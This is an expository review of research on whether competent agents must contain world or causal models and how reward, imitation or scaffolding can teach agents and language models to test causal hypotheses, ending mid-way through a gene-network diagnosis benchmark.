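Suppose the greenhouse's state includes both temperature and humidity, and the agent can predict perfectly how the pair will change after each action. It can then plan for any goal stated in terms of the two. Richens and colleagues show that such a model almost never determines whether one of two variables in the same state causes the other. The agent could therefore plan very well even if its policy doesn't determine whether warmth is drying the air. This would matter once someone installed a dehumidifier, which intervenes on humidity in a way that none of the agent's own actions had.

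Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. The dispute between Brooks and Pearl therefore has a different answer under each theorem. An agent needs a world model to be competent at many long goals, but it needs a causal model in Pearl's full sense only if it must also cope with changes to how the environment works. Even that model reaches only intervention, the second of Pearl's three levels, though this is all an agent needs to justify an action beforehand.

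### An experiment in recovering the model

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with 10 agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents' policies with a simplified version of the algorithm and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

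| Goal depth queried | Mean error after 500 training steps | Mean error after 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error at every goal depth. Deeper goals also reduced it at first, but beyond a depth of about 100 they made almost no difference, presumably because the remaining errors were in what the agents had learned.

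Every agent failed completely at some of its goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The algorithm still worked reasonably well, so good average performance may be enough in practice. This matters because no realistic agent is likely to satisfy that assumption.

It's hard to say how good an error of 0.031 is without knowing which of the 20 possible next states the average covers. If it covers all of them, a table of zeros would have a mean error of 0.05, because the 20 probabilities add up to 1. If it covers only the states that can occur, a table of zeros would have an error of at least 0.2, and 0.031 is impressive.

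A bigger limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it, and the algorithm recovered that table from the agent's choices without direct access to it. The experiment shows that the extraction method works on agents known to have a model. It doesn't test the more contentious claim that agents trained without a model acquire one anyway.

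### Testing the assumptions

Several papers have since relaxed the theorems' assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first considers agents that choose at random. Such an agent could choose between the two options in an either-or goal by tossing a coin, and it would always get at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and the theorem still holds with a looser bound. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the new bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent.

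The goals can also be simpler. In the original proof, an either-or goal has to cover every order in which the successes and failures might occur. Cifuentes instead asks the agent to choose between only two alternatives, getting one result r times in a row or failing to get it s times in a row. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds under partial observability, where the agent doesn't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on how the goals are defined. They refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve them without ever finding out that it has. They also have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until the right events happen. It only has to know which option random wandering is more likely to achieve. Cifuentes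 notes that the result might fail if time mattered.

If the goals refer instead to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need a model of the underlying world. The greenhouse agent's reward depends only on a temperature it can read, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must know about heater failures unless it also has goals that depend on them.

Both original theorems also assume that the agent knows which task it faces. Richens and Everitt's adviser is told which intervention occurred, although they point out that an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if told. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to work out from experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent must reach that state with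 different memories in each.

The reasoning is simple for a fork where the correct turn is left in one world and right in the other. An agent with the same memory in both worlds goes left with the same probability in both. If that probability is 70%, it fails 30% of the time in one world and 70% in the other. No probability of going left makes both failure rates less than one half.

This applies to the two hypotheses about the cold greenhouse. On the first night, the same action is best under both, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish between them. On the colder night, the best action depends on which hypothesis is true, so a nearly optimal agent must remember something that distinguishes the two situations. It can do so only if earlier events produced some evidence of which hypothesis is true.

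Yamin and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows which version it is. The agents were neural networks trained by Q-learning, some with memory and some without:

- An agent with no memory succeeded 19% of the time, which is worse than the 50% it could have got by picking a direction and sticking to it. It often dithered at the fork until time ran out.
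- An agent that could see its last few states and actions succeeded 88% of the time.
- Two agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time.
- An agent with no memory that was simply given the version of the world succeeded every time.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the version from each network's internal state at the fork. On an agent's first arrival, the classifier did no better than chance. After the agent had entered one of the arms and come back, the classifier was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without it. The agent's first attempt served as an experiment that distinguished between the versions, whether or not anything in the network selected it for that purpose.

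Under a second theorem, if the agent's memory is also good enough to predict the value of certain one-step test goals, someone can decode from that memory what each action would do next. In ForkWorld the decoding only partly worked. For one recurrent agent, it reduced the error in predicting the next state at the fork from 46% to 17%. Training may explain some of the shortfall, because a recurrent agent that was told which version of the world it was in still succeeded only 78% of the time.

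The restriction to unmediated tasks seems to matter least. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can change lane occupancy and so affect how other drivers behave. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents able to adapt to changed environments must have learned a causal model in such cases too. The theorem therefore extends to the greenhouse agent, whose actions change the temperature.

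All of these extensions still assume that the agent is broadly competent, which is the assumption real agents are most likely to violate. The CoinRun agent violated it as soon as the coin moved, so neither theorem implies that it had a causal model. But a failure doesn't prove that an agent lacks one because, as Richens and colleagues point out, the agent may have learned a good model and plan badly with it.

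### Evidence that an agent uses its model

An agent could choose its actions from a huge table that lists the right first action for every goal. For the igniter goals, the table lists "close the vent" for every k up to 6 and "open the vent" from 7 onwards. Anyone can work out from these entries that the igniter lights about 65% of the time, but the table doesn't contain that number and the agent never calculates it. The table has a model in the theorems' sense, but it stores no prediction that the agent could consult or report.

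Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Brooks could therefore accept the theorem and still deny that the agent needs an explicit model. But he would have to give up the hope that avoiding explicit models makes learning easier, since a general agent's policy must contain the same information either way.

The recovered model also describes the real environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. If Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, including its mistakes. This would be useful for checking an agent's explanation, but it assumes from the start that the agent acts on a model. It would also take many queries, because the algorithm has to estimate each combination of state, action and next state separately,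 and even the 20-state environment has 2,000 of them.

Showing that an agent uses a model requires looking inside the agent and changing something there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push may make the level impossible. The agent was a recurrent neural network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner.

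Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes could predict how the agent would later step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. These predictions formed a plan, which the network extended and corrected as it ran. The researchers then altered the activity to represent a different plan, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. This test, like changing the −6 in the greenhouse agent's equation, gives much better evidence that the agent uses the plan than a high score does.

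Richens and Everitt describe a similar result from 2022 for a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they edited it, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training data.

The editing is important in both cases because researchers have to train a probe, so when a probe succeeds, the knowledge could be in the probe rather than the network. The Sokoban result shows that the network represents the moves the agent is going to make and their effects on the boxes, but not that it could predict the effects of any move someone asked about. But this agent learned to plan from a single game. The broad competence assumed in the theorems guarantees a model, but an agent may acquire and use one without being nearly so general.

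A network can also predict well without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as a simple function of the masses and the distance. The forces it output didn't follow that law. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit them, they got nonsensical ones that differed between samples of solar systems.

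The result is what one would expect if the network had learned shortcuts that work for orbits but not for forces, though it might still encode the law in some form that a little extra training failed to bring out.

The network doesn't contradict the theorems, because it was not an agent. It had no goals and didn't have to cope with interventions. To predict undisturbed orbits, it's enough to know their shapes and how fast the planets move along them, as Kepler did before Newton was born. Newton's law also lets us work out where the planets would go if the sun lost half its mass, which we couldn't do from a list of past orbits.

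## Testing a causal hypothesis, and whether reward teaches it

On the first cold night, the greenhouse agent can close the vent and earn its reward without learning why the greenhouse is cold. To find out, it could leave the vent open and switch the heater off for a few minutes. If the heater was already broken, the temperature will stay at 4 degrees (10 + 0 − 6). If the heater was working and the cold weather is the cause, the temperature will fall to −4 (2 + 0 − 6).

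Switching things off to see what happens is only exploration. To test a causal hypothesis in the full sense, an agent needs:

- two or more rival hypotheses, such as a dead heater and a cold night
- a prediction from each hypothesis, recorded before the agent acts
- an intervention for which those predictions differ
- a rule for revising the hypotheses once the result is in

The agent has to make its predictions before the test because it can reconcile almost any result with a favourite hypothesis afterwards. If it was convinced that the heater worked, it could see the reading stay at 4 and conclude that the weather had warmed by 8 degrees during the test.

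The usual revision rule is Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the result and lowers that of the others. But suppose the reading falls to 1, which neither hypothesis predicted. A weakened heater that adds 3 degrees instead of 8, on a night when B is 7, would explain both readings (7 + 3 − 6 = 4 and 7 + 0 − 6 = 1). An agent that can only redistribute probability between its two original hypotheses will never consider this explanation, so a good rule also needs a way to add new hypotheses.

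### Expected information gain

The standard measure of how informative an experiment is likely to be starts from entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the probabilities p of the hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after its result y:

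EIG(x) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | x, y) ]

Here θ is the unknown that the agent wants to learn, in this case which hypothesis is true. The average covers every result the agent considers possible, weighted by its probability. With equal priors and no noise, the greenhouse agent's options on the first night are:

| Action at a reading of 4 | Reading if the heater is dead | Reading if the weather is cold | Information | Reward |
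|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the heater off | 4 | −4 | 1 bit | None during the test |
| Replace the heater | 12 | 4 | 1 bit | Only if the heater was dead |
| Close the vent | 10 | 10 | 0 bits | Always |

The action that always earns the reward is the only one that provides no information.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) gives a second form of the same quantity alongside the first. This form is the agent's uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the true hypothesis. Tossing a coin is not a good experiment, because knowing about the heater wouldn't help anyone predict how the coin lands.

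Noise and prior knowledge both reduce the information gained. If draughts lead the agent to misread the result one time in ten, switching the heater off yields about 0.53 bits. If the agent is already 95% sure that the heater is dead, even a perfect test yields only about 0.29 bits on average.

Expected information gain doesn't account for the resources an experiment uses or how useful its answer is. Replacing the heater provides the same bit of information as switching it off, but requires buying a new heater. An agent trained only on reward will have to discover for itself that information is sometimes worth the resources needed to get it.

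### Experimenting for the sake of a later reward

Early evidence that reward can teach an agent to test causal hypotheses came from Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues' *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained a recurrent neural network with a model-free method on many small causal systems. Each system had five variables, and each variable's value was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a little noise, with weights of −1, 0 or 1. One variable with no causes was always hidden, so it could act as an unseen confounder.

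In every episode the network faced a new system and had four steps to investigate it. At each step it chose one of the four visible variables, set it to 5 and observed the values of the others. In the quiz that followed, the environment set a random visible variable to −5 and showed the network which one. The network then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Suppose A affects B with a weight of −1. Setting A to −5 raises B to about 5, so a network that has found this link can earn that much by picking B.

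The agent received no reward for the investigation steps, only a penalty of 10 for trying to answer the quiz early, so any incentive to investigate well had to come from the quiz.

For the final evaluation, Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network's weights and gave it 408 systems with structures it had never encountered. The network could therefore store what it learned about a new system only in its memory during the episode. This is meta-learning, in which slow training across many tasks produces a network that can learn a new task quickly.

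The network that chose its own interventions earned significantly more than one that had to investigate at random. Dasgupta and colleagues also compared it with a network that could not intervene and instead saw cases where its chosen variable happened to equal 5. The intervening network was only marginally better overall, but it was clearly better when the quiz variable shared a hidden cause with another variable. In those cases an intervention provides information that observation can't, so the pattern suggests that the network was using causal information and not just correlations.

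In a further, counterfactual task, the network had to identify which variable would have been highest in the last investigation step if the quiz intervention had replaced its own. A network trained on this task did better than the ordinary intervening network, but only where the random noise from that step decided the answer, which is again where the theory predicts an advantage.

The evidence that the network designed good experiments is weaker. It had four steps to investigate four visible variables, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that, without noise, working out the system generally takes one intervention on each variable. A network could learn to set each variable once, in the same order every time, without using any hypotheses. This fixed routine should beat random investigation, because four random choices cover all four variables only 9% of the time. The researchers would have needed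 to compare the network with this routine to show that the network's experiments depended on earlier results.

We also can't tell from the rewards whether the network represented rival hypotheses or predicted results before acting. It behaved as if it had drawn the right conclusions from its interventions, which is an important part of testing a hypothesis but not all of it.

### Rewarding a verdict

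A more direct approach is to give the agent a hypothesis and reward it for judging correctly whether the hypothesis is true. Marino, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in four simple simulated worlds. In one, the agent walks around a small grid, picks up items and combines them at a crafting table. It might receive the hypothesis that crafting with a stick at the table produces a torch. The rules change in every episode, half of the hypotheses are true, and the opening view gives no clue about which. The reward is

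R = +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong verdict, and 0 for any other action

Standard reinforcement learning performed poorly on this task, so Marino and colleagues split the agent into two networks. A policy network chose the actions and when to stop, and a prediction network then used the last few observations to judge whether the hypothesis was true. The researchers also trained the prediction network directly on the correct answers, which should have made the task much easier. Accuracy stayed at chance in three of the worlds and reached only about 60% in the fourth.

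Each network needed the other to learn first. To recognise a true hypothesis, the predictor had to see the relevant change, such as a stick becoming a torch, but an untrained policy almost never picked up the stick, carried it to the table and crafted. The predictor therefore had to guess. Because half of the hypotheses were true, its average reward was zero whatever the policy did, so the policy received no signal that picking up the stick would have helped.

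Marino and colleagues confirmed this in the crafting world by replacing either the policy or the predictor with a perfect version. In both cases, the other network learned quickly.

They solved this by pretraining the policy on hypotheses that divide into a precondition, an action and a postcondition. In the torch example, the precondition is being at the table with a stick, the action is crafting, and the postcondition is that a torch exists. During pretraining, the policy was rewarded for changing whether the precondition and postcondition were true shortly before it stopped, without having to give a verdict. In the greenhouse, this would be like rewarding the agent for turning the heater on or off and making the temperature change. Once the policy had learned to produce relevant events, the predictor had something to learn from, and training on verdicts worked.

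The researchers then added hypotheses of other kinds, such as "the door is independent of the blue switch". They either kept the pretrained policy fixed or continued to train it along with the predictor. The average accuracies were:

| World | Fixed policy, three-part hypotheses | Fixed policy, other hypotheses | Further-trained policy, three-part hypotheses | Further-trained policy, other hypotheses |
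|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that may open a door | 91.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| A block that may open a door | 87.9% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Crafting | 92.8% | 61.8% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 92.0% | 76.3% | 93.4% | 91.6% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because Marino and colleagues dropped any training run that scored below 90% on the three-part hypotheses before moving on to the others. They also found that false hypotheses were harder to recognise than true ones in most of the worlds. Perhaps this is because seeing a single torch is enough to confirm a hypothesis, whereas an agent that sees no torch must also be sure that it met the precondition.

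Rewarding the agent for its verdicts was not enough for it to discover experiments, so the researchers had to build in an idea of what a relevant experiment looks like. They also supplied the hypothesis, so the agent never had to think of an explanation or an alternative to it.

### Copying an experimenter

An agent could also learn to experiment without any reward, by imitating an expert. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict an expert's actions in systems of five variables. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn. It then used the results to choose the intervention that would raise a given target variable the most.

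The expert's first phase is easy to copy because it is always the same round of interventions, but using the results is difficult. To check whether the network could do this, Lampinen and colleagues removed every system in which variable D affected variable E from the training data, then tested the network on systems where E depended most strongly on D. The network had to discover this link through its own interventions and act on it, and it still earned close to the best possible reward.

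Simpler rules could have earned some of that reward, such as repeating whichever earlier intervention had produced the highest value of E. The network's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched this rule, a similar one based on the largest change, or two based on correlations.

A harder version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The network learned to intervene once on each of those and leave the rest alone, even for combinations missing from the training data. But because the cue identified which variables to investigate, the network didn't have to choose each experiment based on the last result.

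Lampinen and colleagues also report that a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, could generalise strategies of this kind from a few worked examples in its prompt. The examples had to include explanations and reasoning. Predicting explanations had also helped earlier agents learn to experiment. Language models are trained on text describing many experiments, so they may be able to run one before they receive any reward. They may not do so unprompted, though, and *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports clear limits in current agents.

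### Rewarding language models for information

More recently, researchers have trained language models with a reward for gaining information. Kriz and colleagues did this with Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden target by asking questions answered yes, no or maybe. They fixed a list of 200 animals and had a larger model, GPT-5, estimate how likely each answer to a question was for each animal. They used these estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain, which served as the reward for a small open model, Gemma-4-E4B.

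If all 200 animals are equally likely, a question that divides them in half has an expected information gain of 1 bit, while "Is it a horse?" has an expected gain of about 0.05 bits. If the animal is a horse, the actual gain from that second question is 7.6 bits, so rewarding actual gain would reward a lucky guess. Kriz and colleagues tried rewarding each, and training on expected gain worked better for animals, plants and countries, but not for celebrities.

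The model wrote its reasoning before each question. After training on animals alone, it solved more games than the untrained model in all four categories. Reasoning before each question had lowered the untrained model's success rate. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. Because the reward scored only the questions, these results don't show that the written reasoning faithfully explained why the model asked them.

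Kriz and colleagues then trained a model on a medical version of the game and tested it on simulated consultations. The model asked five questions, and GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the answers. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains amount to four more correct diagnoses in the first group and five in the second, so the improvement is encouraging but not firmly established.

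The reward also depends on having the right list of hypotheses. When the researchers trained a model on a list that contained only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" got no reward, since the answer was always yes. That model did worse than the untrained one when the target was not a mammal. The greenhouse agent that knows only about dead heaters and cold nights has the same problem, because it gets no reward for looking for a weak heater.

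The timing of the reward matters too. In *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a model tries to identify a secret number by asking about its properties. Most of its reward for each question is the fraction of the remaining candidates that the answer eliminates. The researchers trained the same small model twice with the same reward function, once giving every question in a game credit based on the total for the whole game, and once giving each question credit for its own result.

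| Model | Games solved | Questions that were new but eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Credit for the whole game | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Credit for each question | 45.3% | 18.6% |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable general model with no training on the game, solved 43.1%.

A theorem in the same paper helps explain the difference. Suppose one game has a useful question followed by a wasted one, and another has them in the opposite order. If both games earn the same total reward, any rule that uses only the totals must give all four questions the same credit. Nath and colleagues also prove that in some tasks, a player who takes earlier answers into account always wins, while one who ignores them wins at most 2^(1−d) of the time, where d is the number of steps. With ten steps, that is at most one game in 512. A player in these tasks needs to adapt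 to earlier answers, but a reward for the whole game is a poor guide to which questions helped.

These models learned to ask questions but not to intervene. Asking whether an animal has fur doesn't change the animal, and there is no confounding to remove. Expected information gain has the same formula for interventions, but its probabilities have to come from a model of what each intervention would do.

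*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) studies a setting closer to laboratory science. The system elicits a language model's beliefs about a biological question, uses a trained simulator to generate possible results for each available experiment, and picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. It gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompt-only model. The advantage was strongest in two of the three domains, and in the third the leading methods were statistically tied. Because a formula chooses the experiment, the result shows that the model's beliefs and the simulated outcomes are good enough to guide the choice, but not that the model would choose well on its own.

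*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) divides the work differently again. The language model only answers questions about what interventions would do, and the questions are chosen so that rival causal graphs imply different answers. A separate Bayesian calculation then decides between the graphs. The paper proves that this procedure converges on the right graph and that, under certain assumptions about how training changes a network, fine-tuning cannot separate very similar graphs. But if the model is badly wrong about the effects of interventions, the calculation will presumably be wrong too.

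### Recording predictions before the experiment

All four parts of a test appear explicitly in a system that Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, built around existing language models. It keeps several rival structural causal models at once, each with its own causal links, hidden variables, equations and parameters. In each round, the language model does the following:

1. It works out which values of the hidden variables would best fit each causal model to the past results.
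2. It chooses an intervention for which the causal models' predictions differ as much as possible.
3. It records each causal model's prediction.
4. It runs the experiment and compares the result with every prediction.
5. It describes in words the pattern that each causal model failed to capture.
6. It edits the causal models to fit, changing parameters and equations where that is enough and adding or removing links and hidden variables where it isn't.
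7. It discards any edited model that is inconsistent or contradicts earlier results.

The editing step lets the system go beyond its original hypotheses. In one simulated world, it first hypothesized a force that weakened in proportion to distance. This predicted too strong a force at medium distances, so by round 30 the system had added a factor that made the force fade faster. By round 59 it had corrected the remaining errors at short range and found the true law. The greenhouse agent would need the same ability to get from a reading of 1 to the idea that the heater is weak.

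Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the success rate for a single attempt rose from 7% to 56%, and the average prediction error fell by a factor of about 100. On 45 simulated gene networks, with GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of networks recovered without mistakes rose from 19% to 77%.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Their measure was a score for how well the agent explained the mechanism of each physical world:

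| Version, all with GPT-5.5 | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% |
| Causal models rewritten freely instead of edited step by step | 70.7% |
| Only one causal model at a time | 63.3% |
| Ordinary agent without EvoSCM | 51.6% |
| Hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

The system did worse than an ordinary agent when its experiments were random, which is good evidence that the choice of experiment matters. But the version with a single causal model still scored 63.3%, even though it had no rival hypotheses to compare. So some of the benefit presumably comes from planning experiments around an explicit model, whether or not they distinguish between hypotheses.

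Zhao and colleagues argue that recording predictions first is essential because it prevents rationalisation after the event. This is plausible, but they did not test a version that removed only that step, so its contribution is unknown.

The causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol developed also helped a weaker language model, Qwen3.6, whose explanation score rose from 31% to 74% when it received them. Much of what the system learned was therefore in the causal models, where a person could read and check it.

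EvoSCM's experiments come from the procedure around the language model rather than from reward training. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) likewise relies on a tool, rather than reward training, to list the causal explanations that fit the evidence and suggest observations that could distinguish between them. A careful procedure can therefore produce tests using a model that has never been rewarded for testing.

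### Which rewards lead to tests

A greenhouse agent rewarded only for the temperature has no reason to test the heater on the first night if it expects no colder weather. It might also earn 1 for a correct verdict on the heater and lose 1 for a wrong one, as in Marino and colleagues' experiment, while the test again reduces its reward by 0.5. If it has no idea whether the heater works, a guess is worth 0 on average and a test is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it should test. If it is 95% sure that the heater is broken, a guess is worth 0.9 and it should skip the test. At 75% confidence, both options are worth 0.5. Rewarding verdicts therefore encourages testing only while the agent is fairly unsure, which is one reason it helped that half of Marino and colleagues' hypotheses were true.

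A large enough reward for information can lead the agent to test at higher levels of confidence. When the agent has no idea of the answer, it should test if the reward is more than 0.5 per bit. At 95% confidence the test yields only 0.29 bits, so the reward would have to be about 1.75 per bit. If information were the only thing rewarded, the agent would have no reason to close the vent.

With a delayed reward like Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz, the designer doesn't have to decide how much to reward the agent for gathering information. The agent investigates because the answer will change what it should do later. This works only if the training tasks vary. If the heater were at fault in every training episode, the agent could learn to replace it straight away, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right.

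Even a suitable incentive can fail. Marino and colleagues' agent had good reason to experiment but almost never tried a relevant action by chance. Nath and colleagues' training on whole games didn't show clearly enough which questions had helped. Both groups got much better results by rewarding intermediate steps.

None of these rewards requires the agent to state a prediction, so an agent trained on them can choose a good intervention and draw the right conclusion from it without recording what it expected to happen.

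## Agents that succeed without finding the cause

An agent can warm a cold greenhouse by closing the vent, whichever fault made it cold, so its success doesn't show that it knows what went wrong. To measure how often agents repair things they can't diagnose, researchers need a system whose fault they know and the agent doesn't, and they have to score the repair and the diagnosis separately. Several groups built such tests for language models in 2026.

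### Repairing a gene network

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave seven language models simulated organisms to investigate. Each organism has 20 genes, three outside signals that act on the genes, and three traits that the agent can measure. Apart from a little noise, the activity of gene i settles at

sᵢ = σ( β ( Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ ) )

Here wᵢⱼ is the positive or negative influence of gene j on gene i, cᵢ is the total effect of the active signals, bᵢ is the gene's bias, and β sets how sharply the gene responds. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The genes and signals have invented names, so a model can't rely on biology from its training data.

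In a sick organism, one gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is permanently on, and at least one trait is outside its healthy range. The agent can run up to 31 experiments, enough to try every gene once with a few left over. It can block, boost or dampen genes and switch signals on, and after each experiment it sees the three traits but not the genes. It then predicts the results of combinations it hasn't tried, and names the faulty part and the type of fault.

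The agent must commit to this diagnosis before it can try a rescue, an intervention meant to return the traits to normal. Otherwise, it could find a rescue by trial and error and work backwards to a diagnosis.

These are the average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty:

| Agent | Prediction | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 35% | 100% |
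| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79% | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 8% | 10% |

A diagnosis with the right gene but the wrong type of fault earned half credit. With only 20 organisms, the margin of error on Opus's diagnosis score is ±24 percentage points. The error ranges for diagnosis and rescue don't overlap for the four models with rescue scores of 90% or more, but they do for the other three.

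This is partly because a rescue is easier to find than a fault. The agent experiments on the sick organism, so if it tries every gene, it may well see the traits return to normal, and then it only has to repeat that intervention. The gene it changes might be downstream of the fault and only compensate for it. A simple program that blocks each gene once and adds up the effects, without modelling the network, scored 70% for rescue and 10% for diagnosis.

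The rescues weren't luck, though. A program that ran no experiments scored only 20%. Doing nothing scored 15%, because in three of the organisms the abnormal trait is so close to its healthy range that noise can push it back. The successful agents had learned what some of their actions do, which is real causal knowledge, but they often hadn't learned what was wrong with the organism.

Good predictions don't guarantee a diagnosis either. Another comparison program had the form of the equation above but not its weights, and it systematically blocked and boosted the genes. It scored 93% on prediction and 10% on diagnosis.

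### Where the diagnosis fails

Gogleva and colleagues then used 420 sessions on 60 organisms to look for where the investigation goes wrong. In this analysis, they counted a diagnosis as correct only if it named both the right part and the right type of fault.

They first examined how much the models explored. The models averaged between 7 and 24 experiments per session, and those that ran more tended to diagnose better. But within each model, sessions with more experiments than the model's median did no better, with a diagnosis rate of 26% compared with 29% for those below it. Opus and Sonnet tried every gene in every session and still got many diagnoses wrong.

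Perhaps the experiments couldn't reveal the fault. To check, the researchers simulated every possible fault in every organism, along with the result of every available intervention:

| Organisms | Number | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true fault fits the first readings | 14 | 31% |
| Other faults fit, but experiments can rule them out | 39 | 30% |
| No experiment can rule out at least one other fault | 7 | 12% |

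The seven impossible cases are too few to explain the failures. Oddly, agents did no better when only one fault fitted the readings. That would make sense if they couldn't work out which faults fitted.

About 24% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, meaning that their results depended on which fault was present, compared with 19% for random choices. Gogleva and colleagues liken this weak preference to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits a hypothesis one already holds. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this bias in language models in *Failing to falsify*. The weak preference isn't quite the same as confirmation bias, since an agent with no hypothesis would also choose about as well as chance.

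But the agents ran so many experiments that they usually came across discriminating evidence anyway. In 91% of the sessions where such evidence was available, the agent obtained some before committing to a diagnosis. It then ran a median of 16 more experiments, so the evidence didn't come too late. Only 30% of these sessions ended in a correct diagnosis.

The 91% slightly overstates how much evidence the agents had, because one result may rule out only one rival. In 15 of the 39 organisms with resolvable rivals, no single experiment rules out all of those rivals.

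In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a fault in G008, though none was decisive by the researchers' standard. The agent ran another 14 experiments and then blamed G008. When it could no longer change that diagnosis, it ran a decisive experiment, in which a trait came out at 0.60 instead of the 0.79 expected from a fault in G008. Its rescue succeeded despite the wrong diagnosis.

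Agents had even more trouble with faulty signals. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman et al., 2026), which introduced the simulated organisms, describes eight with a signal that is permanently on. This fault can look just like a gene stuck at high activity. Agents can test for it by switching on the suspected signal, because nothing will change if it is already on. They ran this test in 36 of 56 sessions but received credit for their diagnosis in only one session, and that was half credit. These counts may change because, according to a note on the paper, later software fixes affect some of its results.

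### Testing in both directions

The successful sessions had one thing in common. The agent had usually pushed the truly faulty part both up and down before naming it:

| Tests of the true cause before the diagnosis | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

The pattern holds for all seven models. Such tests plausibly help because a gene stuck at high activity should barely respond to a boost but respond strongly to a block, and neither result is as informative alone.

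However, this is only a correlation, and Gogleva and colleagues point out that the causation could be reversed. An agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it thoroughly, so the thorough testing may just result from a good guess. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to make agents test in both directions, including on genes they don't suspect, and see whether they diagnose more faults.

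### Predicting what each hypothesis implies

To find out what the models could do with good evidence, the researchers gave every model the same experiment logs from 43 real sessions, nearly all by Opus, with varying amounts of help. In a simpler version, they gave the model only one discriminating result.

| What the model received | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|
| One result, two possible faults, and what each predicts | 97–100% |
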